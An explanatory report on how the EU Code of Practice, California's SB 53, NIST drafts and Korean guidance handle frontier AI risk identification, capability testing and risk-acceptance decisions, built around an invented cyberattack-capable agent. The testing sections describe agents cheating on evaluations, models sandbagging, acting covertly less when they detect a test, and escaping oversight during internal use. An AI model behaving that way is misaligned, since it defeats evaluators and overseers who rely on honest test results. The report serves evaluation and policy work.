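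SB 53 covers the narrowest range of harms of the four but is the most explicit about internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model within its own company. A large developer's framework must cover the risk from internal use, including the chance that a model gets round the company's oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Under the Code, a signatory may keep using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, but the fixed deadline for a first full assessment is the model's release to the market. A company that used the vulnerability-finding agent only on its own systems for a year might therefore run only the lighter tests in that time.

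### Methods for finding risks

Most developers will begin by reading, and the Code suggests literature reviews, web searches, studies of competing products, incident databases and forecasts. This takes little effort and finds risks that others have already described. Published catalogues of AI risks also help developers notice risks they might have missed, and give different teams the same vocabulary. But Koessler and Schuett, whose work Ziosi and colleagues review, warn that a catalogue can also make people feel they have covered everything. Incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports, which tend to follow public attention more than severity.

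Experts can identify risks that the written record doesn't contain, especially in a structured discussion. One established method is the hazard and operability study, in which a group applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each thing a system should do. For the agent that should test the customer's servers, "more" could mean that it also tests somebody else's servers, "less" that it tests only half of the customer's servers and the customer assumes the rest are safe, and "no" that it does nothing but reports success. The results depend on who takes part. A panel of security engineers may think of many ways to break in but overlook the exhausted volunteers, which is a good reason to use the interviews and community consultations that the Code also suggests.

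In open-ended red-teaming, testers explore the model without a fixed set of tasks. The Code places this under analysis, but its purpose there is to find unexpected behaviours, which belong on the list of risks. It can reveal behaviour that experts have not imagined or described in papers. However, it needs a working model, so it comes late, and it stops when time or money runs out. Because testers see the model as the developer built it, they may also learn little about the products that other companies will make from it.

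Engineers in older industries often draw fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts with the harmful event and works backwards through its causes. In the water scenario, the attackers get their exploit only if the agent can write one, *and* they have access to the agent, *and* the filter fails. They can get access with a paid account, *or* a stolen password, *or* a stolen copy of the model. An event tree works forwards from an earlier event, along paths that end in different amounts of harm. After the agent finds the flaw, the filter may or may not stop the exploit, and the program's maker may or may not issue a repair in time.

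The trees make gaps visible. For example, a filter on the company's own servers does nothing against someone with a stolen copy of the model. But people can only draw a tree for a harmful event they have already thought of, and simple trees encourage them to treat each failure as independent. In the scenario, the attackers' story about a security firm caused both the account check and the filter to fail.

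That problem is worse for frontier models than for most machines. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers developed the classical methods for bounded, predictable systems, and that these methods work less well for general-purpose models. They cite Koessler and Schuett on the fishbone diagram, another way of working backwards from an event to its causes. It is useful when uncertainty is high but unsuitable for analysing competition between developers, where each company's rush makes the others rush too. Newer proposals start from the AI system's features, such as its capabilities, knowledge and affordances, and trace how each could lead to harm.

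Some risks will appear only after release. When the Code's signatories met on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to assess systemic risk using data on how people use a model, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Usage data might show that thousands of customers had begun to accept the agent's repairs without reading them, which no expert panel could have known before release. By then, however, some of the faulty repairs would already be in use.

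### Open lists and closed lists

Regulators disagree about how much of the list of risks to fix in advance. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Code's drafters "seesawed" on the definition of systemic risk, and early drafts included infringement of fundamental rights among the named risks. In the final text, risks to fundamental rights are one of the five types from which developers draw candidates. Developers therefore fully assess an infringement only if they conclude that it is systemic.

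The best argument for a closed list is that outsiders can enforce it. An official can ask for a company's assessment of biological weapons risks and see at once if there is none. Showing that a company should have thought of faulty repairs is much harder. With a closed list, companies also know in advance what they have to do, and the public can compare their reports. The chairs of the Code's drafting groups give a different reason for a narrow scope in their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They want the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities, because that is the core of the Act's definition.

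A closed list goes out of date, however, and its limits are partly arbitrary. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A later analysis by the same committee gives the threshold as more than 50, and neither number is a natural cutoff for a catastrophe. The annual review of SB 53's definitions covers which models and developers fall under the law but not what counts as a "catastrophic risk", so the legislature will have to identify new kinds of harm some other way.

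The Code's open list is also narrower than its five types suggest. A developer can argue that bias and privacy violations are not "specific" to the most advanced models, because older models cause them too, and drop both early. Developers are supposed to resolve doubts about Appendix 1 in good faith, and they must describe their identification process to the AI Office. The Office can question what they left out, but it is unclear how often it will.

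AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the procedure as an improvement on companies' earlier practice because it makes them consider specific types of risk and look at propensities and affordances as well as capabilities. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' frameworks concentrate on capabilities and some propensities, and give less systematic attention to how and where people will use a model. The Code's combination of four fixed risks and an open search looks better than either alone, since SB 53 would miss the faulty repairs. But the four fixed risks will probably have more effect than the open search, because a developer cannot argue for leaving them out.

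### What nobody has solved yet

Ziosi and colleagues list five open problems in risk identification. They regard only one as mainly a failure to apply existing knowledge, namely the neglect of affordances, deployment settings and the ways people interact with AI. A developer could start on it now by asking, for every product, what would change if customers ran a thousand copies, connected it to their email or stopped checking its work.

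Three of the others arise because traditional risk management is poorly suited to frontier AI. Existing techniques handle complex interactions and unknown risks poorly. Unprecedented events are hard to identify by studying the past. Developers often assess a model early, while many harms appear only after other companies have built it into their products. A company that sells access to the vulnerability-finding agent may never learn that a hospital supplier has connected it to live medical equipment.

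The last problem is that there is no agreed way to judge controls at this stage. A proper description of a risk includes the measures meant to contain it and how well they work. In older industries, that information comes from long experience, but many controls for frontier models are only a few years old, and some have no sustained record in real use. In the water scenario, the account check and the filter both fail, but there is little evidence on whether that would happen once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand.

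## Testing what a model can do

In the water scenario, testers need to determine whether the agent can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a large program, and how much it adds to what the four attackers could do without it. Testing the agent alone gives little evidence on the second question. As NIST explains in AI 800-1, its draft on misuse, harm usually takes a chain of tasks, a model may help with only some of them, and attackers may already have other tools that serve them better.

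### Kinds of test

The Code gives a list of examples, from question sets to simulations, and leaves the choice to the developer. For the vulnerability-finding agent, five common kinds might look like this:

| Kind of test | Example | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | 500 multiple-choice questions about software flaws | Whether the model has the relevant knowledge, and how it compares with other models | Knowledge of flaws is not the skill of exploiting them |
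| Task | The agent breaks into a practice server and retrieves a hidden file | Whether the model can carry out the work | Practice servers are simpler than real ones |
| Red-teaming | Security experts spend two weeks trying to make the agent attack a server it should leave alone | That a particular failure can happen | If the experts find nothing, they may have missed something |
| Human uplift study | Half the volunteers get the agent and the other half only the internet | How much the model adds to what people can already do | Slow and expensive, so usually small |
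| Simulation | The agent attacks a copy of a water company's network | Whether the model can connect many steps into one attack | The result depends on how realistic the copy is |

NIST recommends starting with cheap automated tests and moving on to more precise, expensive ones if the results are inconclusive or point to a risk. This order works because a cheap test can show that a model clearly lacks an ability, but a high score on it doesn't establish that the model is dangerous.

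Grading can also introduce errors. It is easy to check a multiple-choice answer, or whether a model retrieved the file from a practice server. Written instructions for an attack are harder to grade, so an expert or another AI model scores them against a rubric. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the EU, the United States and South Korea. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends checking automatic grades against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can easily score.

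The Code's list also includes "model organisms", a term from biology used here for models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers can use them to check whether a testing method works. If a method fails to detect the fault in a model known to have it, a clean result from that method on another model is weak evidence that the fault is absent.

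### The Code's standard for a good test

Appendix 3 of the Code requires tests in a full risk assessment to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The lighter tests at trigger points don't have to meet this standard.

Samwald and colleagues consider a test internally valid when its results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting. Suppose an agent finds seven of ten flaws in a set of practice programs, but public bug reports had described three of those seven before the agent was trained. The agent may have remembered those three. Developers can improve internal validity by keeping test data out of training, using large enough samples, repeating the test under different conditions and reading the record of what the model did.

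External validity is the extent to which a test result holds outside the test. The practice programs might have 2,000 lines of code each, while the water companies' remote-access program has two million. The Code doesn't require a test to copy the real setting perfectly, which would often be impossible or dangerous. A developer can document how the test environment differs from the real setting and how varied it is, so that readers can judge how far the result applies there.

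A result is reproducible if other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Outside researchers can demonstrate this by repeating the work. If a test is too sensitive to publish, the developer can securely give the AI Office the material needed to repeat it.

The developer must also send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples may be enough to show that the model misunderstood the task or kept refusing it, but they won't reveal a rare problem. The AI Office can ask for more.

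### Getting the model to do its best

A model's score depends heavily on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which the Code defines as technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities so that testers can measure the full range it is likely to attain. Testers can give a model more computation to reason with, better prompts, further training, or scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools and keep track of a long task.

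Appendix 3 requires testers to match at least the elicitation skills of the attackers in the risk scenario and the way people are likely to use the model. In the water scenario, the four attackers can write scaffolding but have only a customer's access to the agent. In the scenario where a foreign intelligence service steals the model, the service can retrain it, so the testers have to retrain it too. A developer that writes only the water scenario therefore sets itself an easier test.

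Testers may still have less time or money than a real attacker. NIST recommends accounting for that gap when interpreting the results, but its size is hard to estimate. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much the rate would rise with more engineering. One way to estimate this is to test the agent at several levels of effort. If it finds 20% of the flaws with a simple prompt, 35% after a week of engineering and 36% after a month, the testers are probably near its limit, whereas a rise to 50% after a month would suggest that it could still improve.

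Elicitation can also produce scores that are too high. Testers who keep adjusting a prompt to the same ten programs may end up with a prompt that works only on those ten. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect. It also says that evaluators making comparisons may need to keep prompts and settings constant, depending on what they want to compare, while estimating the most a model can do requires prompts that suit that model.

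Refusals can also make an agent seem less capable than it is. If the agent declines to write an exploit, the test records a failure, even though the agent may be able to write one. Testers should therefore have the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that developers have not trained to refuse. Where appropriate, they should also see its written reasoning and internal activity. A version with so few safeguards would be valuable to a thief, so the Code also requires security measures for the tests.

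The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported methods with this part of the Code. It notes that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible limits on how much text the model could use in cyber tests. In some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Anthropic also reported whether the model succeeded at least once in five attempts, a sensible measure for misuse because an attacker can usually try again.

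The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example, not a fixed minimum, of an appropriate period for designing, debugging and running tests and analysing the results for most risks and methods. That is four weeks, about half the time available to a company that plans to release a model two months after training it. Testers also need enough computing power for long runs and repeated tests, and engineers who can find the software bugs that make a model look weaker than it is.

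### Outside evaluators and the "similarly safe" rule

A company's own testers know its model best, but they work for an organisation that wants to release it. Appendix 3 therefore also requires evaluations by independent external evaluators. They must have expertise in the risk concerned, experience with model evaluations, proper information security, and no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The Code doesn't prohibit paying them, though an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet the independence requirement.

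Like the internal team, external evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and other resources. The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external evaluators' tests without express permission, because it could otherwise learn the questions and prepare the next model for them.

A developer can go without external evaluators in two cases. One is when it has looked for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. It must have started the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter most for biological and chemical weapons because, as NIST notes, the expertise needed to assess some misuse risks is scarce and governments or other holders may guard the information closely.

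The other case is a "similarly safe or safer" model. Suppose the company makes a cheaper version of its agent that is slightly worse at everything. Repeating every outside test would cost a lot and probably teach nobody anything. The company can instead compare the new version with a "safe reference model", separately for each systemic risk. The new version qualifies if:

1. the company foresees no materially different scenario for that risk
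2. the new version scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error
3. the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher

If all three hold, the developer can skip both the external evaluation of that risk before release and the free outside access afterwards. It must still do its own assessment, but it can reuse earlier parts that remain appropriate. Small increases in capability don't disqualify a model if they add no material risk. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

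The rule is reasonable for the cheaper agent, but it allows a reference model that outsiders may never have tested properly. A reference model must normally have gone through the full process, and the AI Office must have its report. However, a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify without this if its developer understands it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

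Small increases in capability can also add up from model to model, because nothing in the definition clearly stops a developer from using each new model as the reference for the next. The developer must add a safety margin for measurement error, and the AI Office can question the comparison, but comparing every new model with the original would be a simpler protection.

### American guidance and the Korean requirements

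In US federal guidance, the Measure function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves the choice of tests largely to the organisation. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces a draft meant to help organisations choose. The draft describes a four-stage method for building a test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) assessment around an organisation's own objectives. It applies to all kinds of AI, from statistical models to agents. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

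The draft AI 800-1 is closer to the Code. It recommends that developers test a model during training, after training and as part of a finished product. It also recommends that they maximise the model's performance in tests, check for overlap between training and test data, and describe each evaluation in enough detail for others to reproduce it. It does not specify a number of days. The draft also recommends comparing test scores with what happened when similar models were in use, which would help show whether the scores predict real outcomes.

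The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates frontier models, published another draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as preliminary guidance for technical staff on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study the reliability of AI agents argue that accuracy alone is an insufficient measure. They are right in the case of a hospital buying an agent, where one that succeeds 60% of the time and fails unpredictably would be of little use, but the same agent could be good enough for an attacker who has time to keep trying.

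Red-teaming is the only method Eichen lists for Korea that tests the model itself. Korea's quarterly update schedule is stricter than the Code's, which leaves most of the timing after release to the developer.

Korea also belongs to the international network whose guide builds on AI 800-2 and cites Appendix 3 of the Code, so the three governments share at least some technical advice. But the guide covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies and tests of what a model tends to do, and refers readers elsewhere for the particular problems of testing agents. These are the methods developers need most for scenarios like the attack on the water companies.

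### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best direct evidence on human uplift in biology comes from a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned some to use language models and the others to use only the internet.

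Only 5.2% of people with language models and 6.6% of those without completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest gap in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% in the other group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The low end of that interval would mean that the models made success less likely.

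Language models had scored well on written biology tests, so these results illustrate NIST's warning that a benchmark may suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm. But the results don't establish that the models gave no help. So few people finished the whole sequence that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on that outcome, and the interval for a typical task includes a doubling of success. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced with more capable ones. Trained biologists might have got more or less out of the models than novices did.

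### Three successes in ten attempts

AISI tests whether models can carry out a 32-step cyberattack on a practice network. In April 2026 it reported that a model had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May it reported 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the ability doubled in a month.

If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is *p*, the chance of three or more successes in ten is

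1 − (1 − *p*)^10 − 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9 − 45*p*²(1 − *p*)^8

The exact 95% interval for *p* runs from about 7% to about 65%. The chance of three or more successes is 2.5% when *p* is at the lower end, and the chance of three or fewer is 2.5% when *p* is at the upper end. The same calculation for six successes gives an interval from about 26% to 88%.

| Successes in 10 attempts | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
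|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

The intervals for three and six successes overlap between 26% and 65%. Overlap alone doesn't settle whether two rates differ, but a direct comparison (Fisher's exact test) also shows no clear difference. If the two sets didn't really differ, nine successes in twenty attempts would split at least this unevenly by chance about 37% of the time. AISI would need roughly 40 attempts in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

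Uncertainty about the success rate is not very reassuring, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten, and an attacker may need only one success. The first complete attack was therefore important even though nobody could estimate the rate precisely. However, AISI's practice network has no defenders to notice and respond to an intruder, so success there doesn't necessarily mean that a model would succeed against a well-guarded company.

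More attempts on the same network would narrow the interval for that network only. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces a report, AI 800-3, that distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the wider range of similar problems. A water company will want to know the accuracy across that wider range, and estimating it requires testing the model on many different networks.

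### Models that cheat or recognise a test

An agent with tools can pass a test by cheating. CAISI built a tool that uses a language model to search records of its past agent tests, and human reviewers checked the successful cases of cheating it reported. NIST describes two kinds of cheating, in which agents either obtained the solution instead of working it out or exploited the way the test awarded points. Such cases can be rare enough for spot checks to miss, so NIST encourages other evaluators to consider similar tools and to report how they review their records.

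Evaluators who find a cheat then have to decide how to score it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it gave three readings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that differ only in how METR scored cheating. A small invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, solves 45 honestly, cheats in 20 and fails in 35:

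| Treatment of cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 45% |
| Leave those attempts out | 56% |
| Count it as success | 65% |

The first result is below the 50% line and the other two are above it. None of the three treatments is right for every purpose. Cheating doesn't show whether the agent could have done the task honestly, so counting it as failure may understate the agent's skill. An agent that broke into the scoring system has also shown a skill that should worry its developer, however the run is scored.

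Models can also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and OpenAI published experiments on training models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from the people they work for. After the training, the rate of covert actions across the tests fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested than when they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

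This problem affects tests of honesty more than tests of skill, because a model can do well on an honesty test just by behaving honestly when its input suggests it is being observed. To hide a skill, a model has to perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and further training on the task will often bring the skill out. The Code requires methods that minimise the risk of deception during tests, but nobody has a method that reliably rules it out. Reading the model's reasoning helps only if the written reasoning includes what drives the model's behaviour.

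### What a passed test supports

A model passes a test for a dangerous capability when it fails to do the task. How reassuring this is depends first on how the task compares with the real attack. NIST describes several ways the two can relate, and failing an easy task can be the most informative result. If a model can't find an obvious flaw in 20 lines of code, it almost certainly can't find a subtle one in two million. Failure at a necessary step of the attack is also good evidence, provided the attackers can't do that step themselves or get help with it elsewhere. A task that requires similar skills supports only rough conclusions.

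The number of attempts also matters. An agent that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 31%, as the table above shows. Testers would need about 370 consecutive failures to bring that upper limit down to 1%. Few developers will run a realistic 32-step attack that many times, so they need supporting evidence, such as records showing that the agent always got stuck at an early step that the attackers couldn't do either.

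Even then, the conclusion holds only for the model as tested, and only for attackers with no more skill or money than the testers had and no better tools. If somebody publishes better scaffolding six months after release, the old result no longer covers what customers can do with the agent. A pass on cyber tests is also not evidence about the model's capabilities in biology, or about how the agent will behave when it does not detect that it is being tested.

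Easy tests also stop being useful as models improve. If a weak model fails on the 20 lines of code, its developer can stop there. A frontier model will solve them immediately, so its developer has to show either that the model fails at harder, more realistic tasks or that its safeguards would stop an attacker from using a skill the model plainly has. The harder tasks cost more to run, and their results leave more room for doubt.

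## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

If an agent completes three of ten attacks on a practice network, its developer still has to estimate how much harm the agent could cause outside the test and decide whether that is too much. The Code splits this work into a risk model (Measure 3.3), an estimate of the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4) and a decision on whether the risks are acceptable (Measure 4.1). Under Measure 4.2, the developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

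### From test results to an estimate of harm

A risk model is roughly a scenario that traces the steps from what the AI can do to the harm people suffer, with a probability or quantity for each step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that listing the steps is useful even before the numbers are added, because it exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence. The Code requires developers to start from the scenarios they have already written and to use state-of-the-art methods, but it doesn't prescribe a formula.

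A simple one for misuse comes from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempted attacks in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The modeller multiplies the three to get the expected harm per year, once for a world without the AI and once for a world with it. The difference between the two results is the expected harm the AI adds.

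In a hypothetical case, 50 criminal groups each attempt two break-ins a year. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so its chance of success, P, is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. Without the agent, the groups find a usable flaw in 10% of attempts, turn it into a working exploit in 20% of those cases, and then get past the defenders half the time, so P is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 1%. The agent raises the chance of finding a flaw to 20% and of turning it into an exploit to 30%, but doesn't help against the defenders, so P becomes 3%. Each successful attack costs its victim €20 million.

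| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 3% |
| Expected successes | 1 | 3 |
| Expected cost | €20 million | €60 million |

Without safeguards, the agent adds €40 million of harm a year. The developer believes its safeguards would remove 80% of that, which leaves €8 million. The developer had set its tolerance months earlier at €10 million of added harm a year, so the agent passes.

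However, the developer had also decided to multiply its estimate by three as a safety margin. This raises the estimate to €24 million, so the agent fails. To pass with the margin, the safeguards would have to remove about 92% of the added harm.

### Which inputs are guesses

Nearly all of these numbers are guesses, though some are better than others. The 1% could come from records of past attacks, but victims don't report every attack. The 3% is extrapolated from practice networks to real ones. Security firms can count only the groups they know about, and the €20 million is an average of losses that vary enormously. The 80% comes from testers who may have tried less hard than real criminals would. The tolerance and the margin are choices, so research can't show that €10 million is the correct figure.

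Small changes to the guesses can reverse the decision:

| Change to one input | Added harm after safeguards |
|---|---|
| None | €8 million |
| Success rises to 2% instead of 3% | €4 million |
| Success rises to 5% instead of 3% | €16 million |
| Safeguards remove 60% instead of 80% | €16 million |
| The agent attracts 30 new groups | €15.2 million |
| Each success costs €30 million | €12 million |

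Without a margin, any one of the last four changes would put the agent over the limit. A margin of three covers each change alone, but not every pair. If the success rate rises to 5% and the safeguards remove only 60%, the added harm is €32 million, four times the original estimate.

The word "probability" is also imprecise. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows that the same AI system can seem to pose a low or a high probability of harm depending on the event chosen. A single interaction rarely causes harm, but the chance that at least one does so during a year can be high. In the invented case, each attempt made with the agent and no safeguards has a 3% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts in a year succeeds is therefore 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%, compared with 63% without the agent.

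Naming the event and the period matters because the Code accepts estimates in words. One of its examples is a matrix entry that reads "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Unless a developer has to name both, it could defend calling the attacks in the invented case either unlikely or almost certain.

An average can also hide the worst outcomes. An attack that costs €8 billion once in a thousand years has the same expected yearly harm as €8 million of damage every year, but a government would probably not treat the two alike. A developer could set a second limit on the chance of any single loss above, say, €1 billion. It would also need a separate measure for injuries, which the sum in euros doesn't include.

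### Two attempts with real data

Researchers led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have published one of the most detailed models of this kind. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state operations. For each kind, the model has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success.

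For one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, the researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. The experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular benchmark tasks, then discussed their reasons and estimated again. This process is slow because a single scenario needed 50 sets of estimates from every expert. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the roles of five different experts. To combine the estimates, they repeatedly drew random values from each expert's range, which produces a spread of possible losses as well as an average.

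With the best AI available at the time, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios but fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think losses fell partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder attackers, and partly because those experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline. Narrower ranges lower the average regardless of how AI affects cybercrime.

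For the ransomware scenario involving smaller companies, the human and simulated experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts disagreed among themselves much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities. In the invented case, the 50 groups and the €20 million would therefore be more doubtful than the 3%. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. They published the figures so that other experts can point to the particular estimate they think is wrong.

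Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that completed AISI's 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an open public service gives them. This implies that unrestricted public access would add around $67 billion of harm a year.

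The authors chose most of the inputs themselves and describe the result as illustrative. They also took the $1 billion from SB 53, where it applies to a single incident, not a year's total. Their checks support only the weaker conclusion that public access would exceed $1 billion even at the low end of the range for cybercrime costs. They found too little evidence to support any figure for biological weapons.

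Where records are missing, modellers rely on expert judgment and revise it as evidence arrives. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods for this, which treat an expert's probability as a degree of belief. Suppose experts put an agent's chance of success at 10%, and their opinion is given the same weight as ten attempts. If the agent then succeeds in three of ten real attempts, the combined estimate is four successes in twenty attempts, or 20%. The weight given to the experts is also a judgment, and they may overrate a danger because it was recently in the news. Ziosi and colleagues call risk modelling for frontier AI "nascent" and add that the limits of expert judgment in this field are underexplored.

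### Tiers, margins and the decision under the Code

The Code doesn't require a tolerance in euros or in lives. For each systemic risk, developers define risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. They may add the model's propensities or an estimate of the risk. For the vulnerability-finding agent, the tiers might be:

1. It finds flaws that somebody has already described.
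2. It completes at least one of ten attacks on an undefended practice network.
3. It completes at least one of ten attacks on a network with active defenders.

A developer must use tiers for the four risks that are always on the list. For any other systemic risk, such as the faulty repairs, it can use different criteria if tiers don't suit that risk.

The developer must define at least one tier above what the model can do. Otherwise a model could reach the top tier before the developer had written anything about what comes next. The developer must also describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

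After setting the tiers, the developer must justify how those tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The overall risk must be judged too because several risks that are each just under the limit could together be unacceptable.

CSET notes that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk but can't adjust it freely just before a release, because they have set the criteria beforehand. A developer can still revise its framework, but it must record what it changed and why and give the AI Office the new version within five business days, so the AI Office would at least see that the limit had changed.

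The safety margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests missing some of its ability, and people getting round the safeguards. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin without giving a number. One approach, described in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, is to use the upper end of the estimated range instead of the best guess. Three successes in ten attempts would then count as a 65% success rate, the top of the 95% interval. A developer that uses capability tiers can also set the trigger for stronger safeguards below the level it considers dangerous. For example, if it thinks an agent becomes dangerous when it can break into seven of ten practice networks, it could require those safeguards once the agent can break into three.

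Measure 4.2 applies to developing and using a model as well as to selling it. A developer must act if the risks are unacceptable or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon will be. It can withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it must also add safeguards and reassess the risks before it proceeds. Its Model Report to the AI Office must include a detailed justification of the decision, the margins used and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. In the invented case, one such condition would be the arrival of 30 new groups.

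### The American and Korean criteria

California leaves more of this decision to the developer. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes SB 53 as requiring developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk that automatically trigger safeguards and disclosure. "Automatically" may be too strong, because the statute leaves much of the procedure open. Developers set the thresholds themselves, and as Anterola and colleagues note, California penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. The fine can reach $1 million per violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

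The statute's casualty and damage figures don't set a probability of a catastrophic event above which a developer has to stop.

A developer following NIST's draft AI 800-1 would have to set its limits while planning and apply them before deployment. Only added risk counts under the draft, so the relevant figure in the invented case would be the €40 million, not the €60 million.

The Korean guidance gives developers five factors to consider: severity, materiality, likelihood, frequency and manageability. In the example, severity is the €20 million, likelihood is the 3%, frequency is the 100 attempts a year, and manageability is the share of the harm that safeguards can remove. Materiality presumably concerns whether the result is large enough to matter. The factors help a developer notice what it has left out, but two developers could agree on all five and still disagree about whether to release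 the model.

### The thresholds companies have chosen

At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Most of the thresholds they wrote describe abilities:

| Company and level | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
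| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level (cyber) | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
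| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind |

The Google DeepMind entry, from the company's September 2025 framework, is the only one of the five that mentions expected harm, but it doesn't define "severe". Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's.

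Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its notes that the scarce experts in CB-2 number perhaps a few hundred worldwide, and that the weapons could have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. People still have to judge whether a model can "functionally substitute" for such an expert, and no test settles that directly.

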